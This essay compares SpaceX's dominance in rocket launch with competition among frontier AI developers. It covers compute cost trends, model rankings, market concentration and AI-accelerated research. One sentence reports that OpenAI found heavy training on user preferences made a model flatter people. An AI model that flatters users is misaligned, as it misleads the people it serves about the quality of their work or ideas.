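High orbits present another difficulty, because Starship's upper stage is heavy and SpaceX wants it back. Suppose the stage, its payload and the propellant it needs for landing weigh 150 tonnes in low orbit, and its exhaust speed is 3.7 kilometres a second. Reaching a geostationary transfer orbit takes another 2.4 kilometres a second or so. By the formula used for Falcon 9's landing, the stage would need

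150 × (e^(2.4/3.7) − 1) ≈ 137 tonnes of propellant.

These are round numbers, not SpaceX's, but the result is more than the roughly 100 tonnes Starship is supposed to carry to low orbit. SpaceX could refuel the stage in orbit, which would take extra launches, or Starship could carry a small separate stage to take the satellite onward. Impulse Space, one of the two companies that joined Lane 1 in July, is developing such a stage.

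The Space Development Agency's satellites fly in low orbits, so they don't have this problem. On 9 October a Falcon 9 launched 21 of them, according to Spaceflight Now. But the satellites are spread over several orbital paths, and moving between them takes a lot of propellant, so the agency would need several launches even if one Starship could lift the whole group. The agency could design later satellites for Starship, but those it has already built or ordered need a rocket more like Falcon 9.

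### What $150 million can buy

Four days after Politico's report, the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital announced a conditional loan of $150 million to Stoke Space to help build a second launch pad at Cape Canaveral for Nova Block 2, a larger version of Stoke's rocket. The office described the loan as a way to expand American launch capacity, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Signs $150 Million Conditional Loan Commitment* (2026). On 9 November the office announced another conditional loan of $150 million, to Rocket Lab. Newsroom America reports that the loan would pay for faster production of engines and composite structures for Neutron, and for more equipment to recover the boosters at sea.

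Neither company had received the money when the Pentagon made these announcements, because both still had to meet financial, legal and technical conditions. Loans of this kind take months to negotiate, so the Pentagon must have begun work on them before Politico's article appeared, although the timing of the announcements suggests a response to the shortage.

The loans would do little to bring forward either rocket's first flight. Rocket Lab's is meant to raise Neutron's flight rate after its first launch, which the company expects in 2027. Stoke's would pay for a pad for a rocket due in 2029, as Schlosser reports in *Stoke Space lines up $150M Pentagon loan for a second launch pad* (2026). Stoke's smaller rocket, Nova, due in early 2027, will carry only about three tonnes when reused, according to the investment site Nexithon Technologies in *The Pentagon Is Paying for Stoke's Second Pad*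 (2026). The same article puts Stoke's total fundraising at $2.3 billion. A loan worth about 7% of that is useful, but lack of money doesn't seem to be holding the company back.

Earlier Pentagon spending gives a better idea of how long this takes. In October 2018 the Air Force agreed to contribute up to $967 million to Vulcan, $792 million to Northrop Grumman's OmegA, and $500 million to New Glenn. It stopped paying for OmegA and New Glenn after it chose SpaceX and United Launch Alliance in 2020, and Northrop Grumman cancelled OmegA before it flew. Vulcan first flew a little over five years after the 2018 agreements and New Glenn a little over six, and in late 2026 the military still couldn't depend on either.

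A new rocket also needs a flight record. By January 2026 Blue Origin was halfway through a four-flight certification plan for New Glenn. If Neutron needs a similar number of flights for Lane 2, it is unlikely to qualify before 2028, even if its early flights go well. Neutron's schedule is also full into the 2030s, so the military would need some of the extra flights the loan is supposed to make possible.

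Rocket Lab and Stoke could become useful suppliers for lighter missions around 2028 to 2030, but that is probably too late to cover the first years of Falcon 9's retirement. Vulcan and New Glenn have already reached orbit, so getting them flying regularly is the Pentagon's best chance of having a second supplier by 2028.

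## What is getting cheaper in frontier AI

SpaceX cut its launch costs much further than its prices, so whether launch became cheaper depends on which cost is meant. The same is true of AI. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well, and then train it further to carry out tasks. Training the model and running it for users both take an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The industry calls this work compute.

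The cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability, such as that of the best model two years ago, is falling quickly, and so is the cost of running a model at that level. The cost of training the best model of the day is harder to estimate, but the leading developers' total spending on compute is tripling or quadrupling every year.

### Reaching a fixed level of capability

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives early examples of falling training costs. Training a program to classify the photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that.

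Costs like these fall because chips do more operations per dollar and because better algorithms need fewer operations. For language models, algorithms matter more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much more. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability number for each model. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

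C = k ln F + b.

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family shared a training recipe and differed mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

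e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

Two of the three families imply a fall of four or fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. The full range of uncertainty runs from no fall to fiftyfold. The method also assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues did not have the data to test. An older estimate, cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), was about threefold. Sixfold is a reasonable central figure, but a calculation that works only if the figure is six and not four is unreliable.

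Hardware adds less, with operations per dollar improving about 1.3-fold a year according to the same document. In 2026 that gain disappeared for anyone who rents chips by the hour. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that rental prices had risen about 30% by May.

### Running a model

Users usually pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. A low price per token can mislead, because some models use far more tokens than others to do the same job. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September but used 62,000 output tokens per task to Astra's 27,000. With Google's 50% discount, Argon still cost about 40% less per task, at $1.99 against $3.26, but at full price it would have cost more than Astra.

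The price of a given level of performance can fall very fast. In November, three weeks after Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, its next model, Neon, matched Carbon's score at less than half the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That comparison uses Carbon's full price, but Google had also launched Carbon at half price, so a customer paying the discounted rate would have seen little of the fall.

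These prices, like those of rocket launches, can be a poor guide to a provider's costs. Model size is better evidence. In August the programmer Simon Willison drew attention to Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters. It scored within a point of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, Qwen takes up 27 gigabytes and fits on a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while GLM-5.2 would need at least ten H100s.

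Newer chips have also improved more at running models than at raw arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

None of this has reduced total spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes usage growing faster than costs fall and calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. This growth in usage also explains how chip rents could rise in a year when a given task became cheaper.

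The most capable models remain expensive to run. On Artificial Analysis's coding tests in November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cost $15.47 per task, more than twice Neon's $6.86, although Neon scored a point higher. Some customers evidently still pay the higher price, either because they value something those tests don't measure or because they haven't switched yet.

### Training the best model of the day

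GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, about twenty times as much as GPT-3 did in 2020. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's overall compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year, and its president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

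Even the richest companies find this spending hard to sustain. According to 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), Google's parent, Alphabet, made $51.4 billion in capital investments in the third quarter and spent $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in.

A single training run costs much less than these totals suggest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models were the best in the world when they came out. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

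In 2023, GPT-4 became the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Starting from GPT-4, even fourfold annual growth would have taken them past 6 × 10²⁶ operations by 2026. Most of the Claude models were trained with less than a sixth of that number.

A rough price is possible. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that in practice. Then 10²⁶ operations take

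10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's chips and cloud bill in 2025 imply a price of about $2 per chip-hour. Prices have risen 30% since then, which brings the rate to $2.60 and the whole run to about $180 million. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. The rest pays for serving customers, experiments, failed runs, and any larger models.

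There may well be larger training runs. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, an online discussion of the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows exceptions. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable, and probably Claude Opus 5.5, used more than 10²⁶ operations. Since these are Anthropic's strongest models, $180 million could be well below the cost of training the best one.

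The cost of the final training run is like the marginal cost of a launch, which excludes the cost of the factory. A developer must also pay for researchers and for the thousands of smaller experiments used to decide what goes into that run. These have become more important if Kaplan is right that recent progress has come more from better algorithms than from extra compute. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* takes a similar view and attributes perhaps 60–80% of progress to algorithms. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test those algorithms.

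### Two effects of the same improvement

According to Pilz and colleagues, the price of hardware determines how many operations a developer's budget buys, and the algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. On a graph of performance against spending, better hardware or algorithms shift the whole curve.

As a given capability gets cheaper, more actors can afford it, which is called the access effect. An actor with a given budget also gets a more capable system, which is called the performance effect. The leading developers benefit from the same improvements as everyone else.

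In the paper's illustration, a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual all keep their budgets constant while efficiency improves. At first none of them can afford to train a model with a particular useful ability. The large developer is the first that can, followed by the company and eventually the individual. By then the large developer is training models with abilities that the other two can't yet afford.

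OpenAI's own measurements show the most capable models improving unusually fast. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The figures measure how badly each model, after the first stage of training, predicts unseen code from OpenAI's own software. This error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI's spending also grew, which accounts for part of the improvement, and the models' usefulness to customers may not have improved seven times as fast.

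### A billion-dollar capability, two years later

Suppose that training a model to a certain level costs $1 billion today and that the cost falls sixfold a year. After two years it is

$1 billion ÷ 6² ≈ $28 million.

That is the access effect, and it brings the capability within reach of many companies and most governments. Meanwhile, a leader that still spends $1 billion gets what would have cost $36 billion at the start. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, two years of better algorithms add 2 × 0.297 ≈ 0.6 to the leader's capability score, slightly more than the 0.56 gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

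The $28 million developer is therefore two years behind. If neither budget changes and both developers always have the same algorithms, it will still be two years behind a decade later. More generally, if the leader's budget is r times the follower's and the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year,

lag in years = ln r ÷ ln g.

With g = 6, a leader with twice the follower's budget is almost five months ahead, and one with ten times the budget is about 15 months ahead.

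The uncertainty in g matters a great deal over two years.

| Yearly fall in cost | Where the figure comes from | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bottom of the range in Ho and colleagues | $1 billion |
| Threefold | Older estimate | $111 million |
| Sixfold | Central estimate in Ho and colleagues | $28 million |
| Fiftyfold | Top of their range | $0.4 million |

The example also leaves out several things that favour the leader. One is that the leader's budget probably won't stay at $1 billion. If it grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, it will reach $16 billion after two years. The follower could still match the leader's old model for $28 million, but the gap between their current models would be about 1.1 points on the capability scale instead of 0.6.

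The follower may not have the same algorithms either. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 and said almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. A follower that gets each improvement a year late would pay $167 million in the example, six times as much. It also has to pay for staff, data, failed runs and the chips to serve its customers.

Other omitted factors favour the follower. Hardware that gets cheaper by a factor of 1.3 a year would bring the $28 million down to about $16 million, provided rents stop rising. A follower can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a shortcut called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so catching up could cost less. Many users don't need to train anything, because they can rent a leader's model or download one whose developer has published its parameters.

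### Who is at the front in late 2026

Artificial Analysis ranks models on an index of nine tests covering office work, coding, science and general reasoning. In April 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place. Google then fell behind for about six months while the other two released stronger models.

The order at the end of October comes from *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (老编聊科技, 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

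| Date | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (57) | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Sol (55) |
| 28 October | Google, Gemini 4 Carbon (59) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (57) |
| 18 November | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Google, Gemini 4 Neon (61) |

Anthropic lost first place to Google and regained it within three weeks, and OpenAI was close behind both times. Only selected users had access to Carbon when it took the lead.

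A lead of a point or two means little. Artificial Analysis cautions that the index may not suit every use. On its separate coding index, Carbon and Opus 5.5 both dropped four points between the October and November reports, presumably because the company had revised the tests. That drop is larger than the gap between first and third place on 28 October.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are clearly frontier AI developers. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are close enough that one could count them too. In October, Meta's Muse Wonder, xAI's Grok 4.7 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro all beat Carbon on one of the nine tests, which measures long office tasks, but none of the three ranked in the top three overall. So there are between three and five American frontier developers, depending on how close to the top a developer must be to count.

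A company's compute doesn't predict its place in this order very well. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. It estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Google's AI laboratory had between 1 million and 2.5 million, Anthropic probably had a little over 1 million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Meta owned 2.3 million but used many to choose which ads and posts to show users. Epoch AI wrote in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI" in compute, but Anthropic had the top-ranked model by November 2026.

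Chinese developers are some months behind. Most of their leading models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run the model. In Epoch AI's October comparison of cybersecurity skills, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. The lag may differ for other skills.

By the formula above, a lag of six or seven months would mean that the leaders spend about two and a half times as much. The real gap in resources looks far larger. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Revenue and data centre size are imperfect measures of training budgets, but the Chinese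 companies seem closer to the leaders than their resources alone would suggest. They are fast followers, developers that reach a leader's earlier level months later and at much lower cost. Published research and distillation probably both help.

The number of organisations that can train a large model will keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that developers will have trained between 103 and 306 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. That scale was the frontier in 2023, so the count indicates little about who will lead in 2028, just as the number of countries that have reached orbit indicates little about who makes most of the launches.

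### SpaceX rents its chips to Anthropic

SpaceX has owned xAI and two data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, since February 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page describes Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

That comes to $15 billion a year, nearly as much as SpaceX's launch and Starlink businesses together brought in during 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025.

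Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying well above the usual rate. At $2.60 per chip-hour, $15 billion would rent about 660,000 H100-equivalents for a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000, so Anthropic is paying a premium unless its part of Colossus 2 is larger than all of Colossus 1. Compute was scarce in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic's sales were growing so fast that it may have cared more about getting chips soon than about their price.

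The rent is $3.75 billion a quarter, about 24% of the AI business's capital spending of $15.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

SpaceX used its spare rockets to launch its own satellites, but a large part of its data centres is used by a competitor whose models are better than its own. On 10 November, according to the International Business Times, Musk said Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that its successor, Grok 5, would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

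## Would falling costs leave one AI developer in the lead?

SpaceX uses most of its cheap launches itself, but it rents many of its AI chips to a competitor with better models. Even within one company, then, Falcon 9's history may not repeat itself in AI. To predict from that history that falling costs will leave one AI developer in the lead, one has to assume five things:

1. One developer's costs fall far below its rivals' costs.
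2. The developer keeps the saving instead of passing it on to customers.
3. It spends the money on a use of its own that increases its scale.
4. Rivals need many years to copy it.
5. Governments don't keep enough rivals at the frontier.

The first four held for Falcon 9. The fifth mostly held too, because the rockets that governments kept flying stayed expensive and flew rarely.

Very few authors have compared AI developers directly with SpaceX. Most writers on competition in AI draw on railways, chip factories, search engines or social networks, but their arguments still help test these assumptions.

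### Cheaper for one company or for everyone

Falcon 9's launch costs fell because SpaceX had reusable boosters and its rivals did not. In AI, most of the algorithms and chips that lower costs reach other developers after a delay. If the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, and rivals get each improvement d years after the leader, then

rivals' cost ÷ leader's cost = g^d.

| Rivals' delay | Costs fall threefold a year | Costs fall sixfold a year |
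|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 |
| 2 years | 9 | 36 |

At the sixfold rate, a developer six months ahead pays less than half as much as its rivals for the same capability. Starlink has a similar advantage over a competitor that buys launches at list price, since the $74 million list price is 2.6 times Eurospace's estimate of what a launch costs SpaceX.

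But an AI developer has to keep renewing its advantage. SpaceX developed reuse once and then had lower costs for a decade while its rivals built new rockets. An AI developer that finds nothing new for six months loses the whole 2.4-fold advantage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been overtaking one another every few weeks or months.

AI developers also find it hard to keep secrets. tmychow's *The Intelligence Consolidation* contrasts them with trading firms, which can bar departing staff from working for a competitor for up to three years and often sue to protect their methods. California, where many AI companies are based, prohibits noncompete agreements.

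In *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib make the fullest case that followers can keep up cheaply. They point out that OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a considerably better model, V3, for just over $5 million. V3 was only slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time. If the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century, they argue, a competitor could have waited a few years, built a parallel line for a fraction of the price and undercut the first company.

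Some critics objected that DeepSeek's $5 million figure left out the cost of the research needed to design a cheap model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research costs too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. They are right about developers that follow, but a developer that wants to lead has to pay for research that nobody has done yet.

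### How many developers the market can support

A large developer may have another cost advantage because it can spread the cost of research and training over more customers. Launch providers spread the cost of factories and launch pads in the same way. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could.

The economist Anton Korinek has studied this possibility with Jai Vipra. *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of their paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes a very competitive market in October 2024, when 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4. But Korinek and Vipra also saw pressure towards concentration. Training was becoming more expensive while running a model remained relatively cheap, and a developer could sell the same model for copy-editing, programming and medical diagnosis.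 Early leaders had also secured much of the available computing power, data and talent.

Goldstein and Salib answer that high fixed costs matter only relative to the size of the market. Training GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion, but they expected OpenAI to earn more than $13 billion in 2025 and to spend perhaps $5 billion running its models. A market that large relative to its fixed costs has room for several companies.

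Goldstein and Salib's comparison counts only the cost of training one model, a small part of what a frontier developer spends. They acknowledge that frontier companies were losing money because of heavy spending on research and growth. Much of that spending is a fixed cost of staying in front, so the comparison should include it.

A rough formula shows what matters. If M is the yearly revenue of the whole market, p is the share left after the cost of running the models, and F is the yearly cost of staying at the frontier, the market can support about

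pM ÷ F developers.

As an invented example, suppose customers spend $200 billion a year, half of that is left after running costs, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $20 billion a year. The market can then support five developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier grows fourfold a year while the money left after running costs only doubles, the market can support two or three developers after one year and only one after two years. If both grow at the same rate, there is still room for five. Investors can keep more developers going for a while by covering their losses.

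Chipmaking is a better precedent than launch for the idea that one AI developer will be left at the frontier, because chipmakers dropped out as the cost of the best factories rose. According to tmychow, 26 companies could make the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, three could in 2020, and now only Taiwan's TSMC can. Computing became drastically cheaper over the same period, but an advanced chip factory now costs about a thousand times as much as one did in the early 1970s.

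tmychow expected something similar in AI. The essay, written when GPT-4.5 was new, projected that a frontier training run in 2028 would cost about $19 billion and need a data centre costing $152–304 billion. Few companies could pay for that. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than about $180 million of computing, by the estimate in the last section. A hundredfold rise in two years looks unlikely, although the leading developers' total spending on compute is already in the tens of billions of dollars.

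Anthropic's revenue has also grown, to a rate of $65 billion a year by August 2026, more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Anthropic may have grown partly by taking business from its rivals, but these figures don't suggest that the market will soon be too small for a second or third developer.

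### Who keeps the saving

SpaceX raised the list price of a Falcon 9 from $54 million to $74 million while its costs fell. AI developers, by contrast, have cut their prices steeply. Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI reduced the cost of generating output by 92% between March 2023 and October 2024. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI first charged $10 per million input tokens for o3, but charged $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025.

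The likely reason is that AI customers have better alternatives. A satellite operator's alternative to Falcon 9 is a more expensive rocket that may have no launches available for years, whereas a company that buys AI can often move its work to a similar model within days. Price was becoming a decisive advantage with many users by August 2026, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026).

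Developers can still charge more for work that no cheaper model can do. Goldstein and Salib argue that which work qualifies keeps changing, because open-weight models can soon do whatever the leaders could do a few months earlier. Anthropic seems to be earning well from such work. Kahn cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the company made an adjusted operating profit in its latest quarter, though that measure may leave out some costs.

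Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT, expects most of the gains to go to the developers' customers and suppliers, and uses American railways as his main comparison. By one estimate, railways in 1890 returned 3.5% a year to their owners and 48% to society as a whole. Landowners, manufacturers and shippers made most of the money. Even the Pennsylvania Railroad, the world's largest freight carrier, lost a fight with its biggest oil customer, Standard Oil, because Standard Oil could send its freight on other lines. Catalini thinks large companies will likewise be able to move their AI work between developers. But a railway's customers could switch only where lines competed, and Catalini accepts that AI developers can charge high prices as long as their models are far enough ahead.

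So far, AI developers have passed on much more of their savings to customers than SpaceX has. This could change if one developer pulled well ahead. That developer might also stop selling its best model and use it only for its own work, so customers couldn't compare that model with others.

### AI research as a counterpart to Starlink

Starlink gave SpaceX a use for launches that no customer would have bought. Many people expected user data to have a similar effect in AI, because a better model would attract more users, whose conversations would help improve the next model. Korinek and Vipra include this feedback loop among the forces that could produce a monopoly.

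The evidence for a strong data loop in generative AI has weakened. *Contested Ground* (2025), a study from the consultancy Charles River Associates, found that the powerful data loops of search engines and social media seemed to be largely absent from generative AI. Goldstein and Salib think this is because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Engineers can create those problems without any users. OpenAI also found that training too heavily on users' preferences made a model flatter people.

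AI research is probably the closest thing an AI developer has to Starlink, which SpaceX launches on its own rockets. If a company's models help it build better models, it can extend its lead by using some of its computing power for research instead of selling it. Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop" and warn that it could let one laboratory pull far ahead.

OpenAI has published some of the best evidence on how far this has gone. In October 2026, its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the figure for March at 23%. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

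If AI did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go

1 ÷ (1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.9 times as fast.

The real effect could be smaller, since researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results. It could also be larger, because agents can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September, OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human staff worked. This doesn't necessarily make models improve three times as fast, particularly if experiments have to wait for chips.

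METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the effect on the models themselves by studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, using internal data and interviews with staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic's models have gained about 29 points a year on a combined test score since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. That is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9.

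METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast.

The 80% is a subjective estimate. METR also judged that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public report omits the evidence for this, so outsiders can't check an important part of the argument.

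The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecast because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Until this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

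A faster pace would not by itself produce a single leader. Suppose Anthropic moves 1.7 times as fast as before, while a rival that starts six months behind keeps to the old pace. After two years, Anthropic will be ahead by

0.5 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.9 years of progress at the old pace.

If the rival instead copies each advance after six months, it stays six months behind. The leader now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in 0.85 years, so the gap in capability is larger than before but doesn't keep growing. To keep the gap at its original size, the rival would have to cut its delay to about three and a half months.

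At least two developers are speeding up at once. OpenAI's own measurements show its models improving much faster since February 2026 (see the last section). Smaller developers can also rent coding agents from the leaders, while Starlink's competitors can't buy launches at Starlink's cost. Unlike SpaceX, which had the only network of its kind for years, no AI developer is the only one with automated research.

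Automated research could still make catching up harder in two ways. First, secrets spread partly because human researchers change jobs, and automated researchers don't take what they know to a competitor. Second, once AI does most of the research, how much a company can do is limited mainly by how many chips it has. A follower can hire a few brilliant people, but it would struggle to match a leader that can run ten times as many automated researchers.

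### When a lead grows by itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) tries to work out when an early lead in AI becomes permanent. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself, so that the income gap keeps widening and no policy the follower could realistically adopt would close it. Sytsma models two economies rather than two companies, and assumes that AI can do all human work.

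The core of the model, once the leader's initial head start has ended and while hardware is plentiful, has two gaps. The technology gap x is the difference in the quality of the two economies' AI, and the deployment gap z is the difference in how widely they use it:

yearly change in x = βz − ax

yearly change in z = ρx − cz.

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases its use. Copying and other forces shrink the technology gap at rate a and the deployment gap at rate c.

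If the technology gap stayed at x, the deployment gap would settle at ρx/c. That would add βρx/c to the technology gap each year, while copying would remove ax. The lead therefore grows by itself if

βρ > ac.

In one of Sytsma's examples, β and ρ are both 0.9, while a and c are both 0.2. The lead grows because βρ (0.81) is greater than ac (0.04). In another, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and a and c are both 0.25. The lead shrinks because βρ (0.005) is less than ac (0.0625).

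A lead can also grow in two other ways. The leader can spend its extra income on hardware, which lets it use more AI and earn more income. This most closely resembles what SpaceX did with Starlink. The leader's AI can also speed up AI research so much that the technology gap widens even without wider use. In the equations, this means a becomes negative.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values, and the lead kept growing in about 80% of them. That share depends heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose for the values, so it isn't the probability that a real lead would keep growing. In about 63% of the random draws, AI research was self-reinforcing from the start.

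In 2,024 simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Self-reinforcing research was present in 1,942 of these, while the hardware loop accounted for 80 and the loop between technology and deployment for two. In this model, using income to buy more hardware can produce an extreme lead, but self-reinforcing research does so far more often.

The cause of a widening gap also affects whether anyone can stop it. Sytsma tested a package of measures that restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its research, starting when the leader's income is five times the follower's. At medium strength, the package prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of cases without self-reinforcing research, but in only 6% with it.

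Companies probably copy one another much faster than the economies in the model do. At Sytsma's highest value for a, 0.3, half of a technology gap takes more than two years to close. A developer that only copies and stays six or seven months behind must be closing the gap at a rate of about 1.8 a year, six times as fast. Followers also make advances of their own, so the true rate of copying is probably lower than 1.8. Even so, the loops would have to be much stronger among companies than among economies for one company to pull away permanently.

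### How long copying takes

SpaceX's rivals took almost ten years to land an orbital booster, but the best Chinese AI developers are only months behind the American leaders. Anyone who obtains a model's weights (its parameters) has a complete working copy, while a company with a full set of Falcon 9 drawings would still need a rocket, a factory and a launch pad.

Newcomers have also become leading AI developers. Goldstein and Salib note that in 2017 Google looked like the obvious future monopolist. It had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had more money and computing power than any startup. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it, though Google has since caught up. The Pentagon's old launch providers also had money and experience, but only one newcomer, SpaceX, overtook them in the 2010s.

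Catching up in AI can be expensive but quick, because a company can buy chips, hire people who have built frontier models, and learn from models that are already on sale. After a disappointing model in 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to lead Meta's AI work. According to Axios, Elon Musk agreed to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion. Blue Origin's founder was also extremely rich and eager to copy SpaceX, but he could not buy a finished orbital rocket.

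Those conditions may not last. The most important one is that leaders keep selling their best models. If a developer kept its best model for internal research, followers would lose the shortcut of training their own models on its answers when they needed it most.

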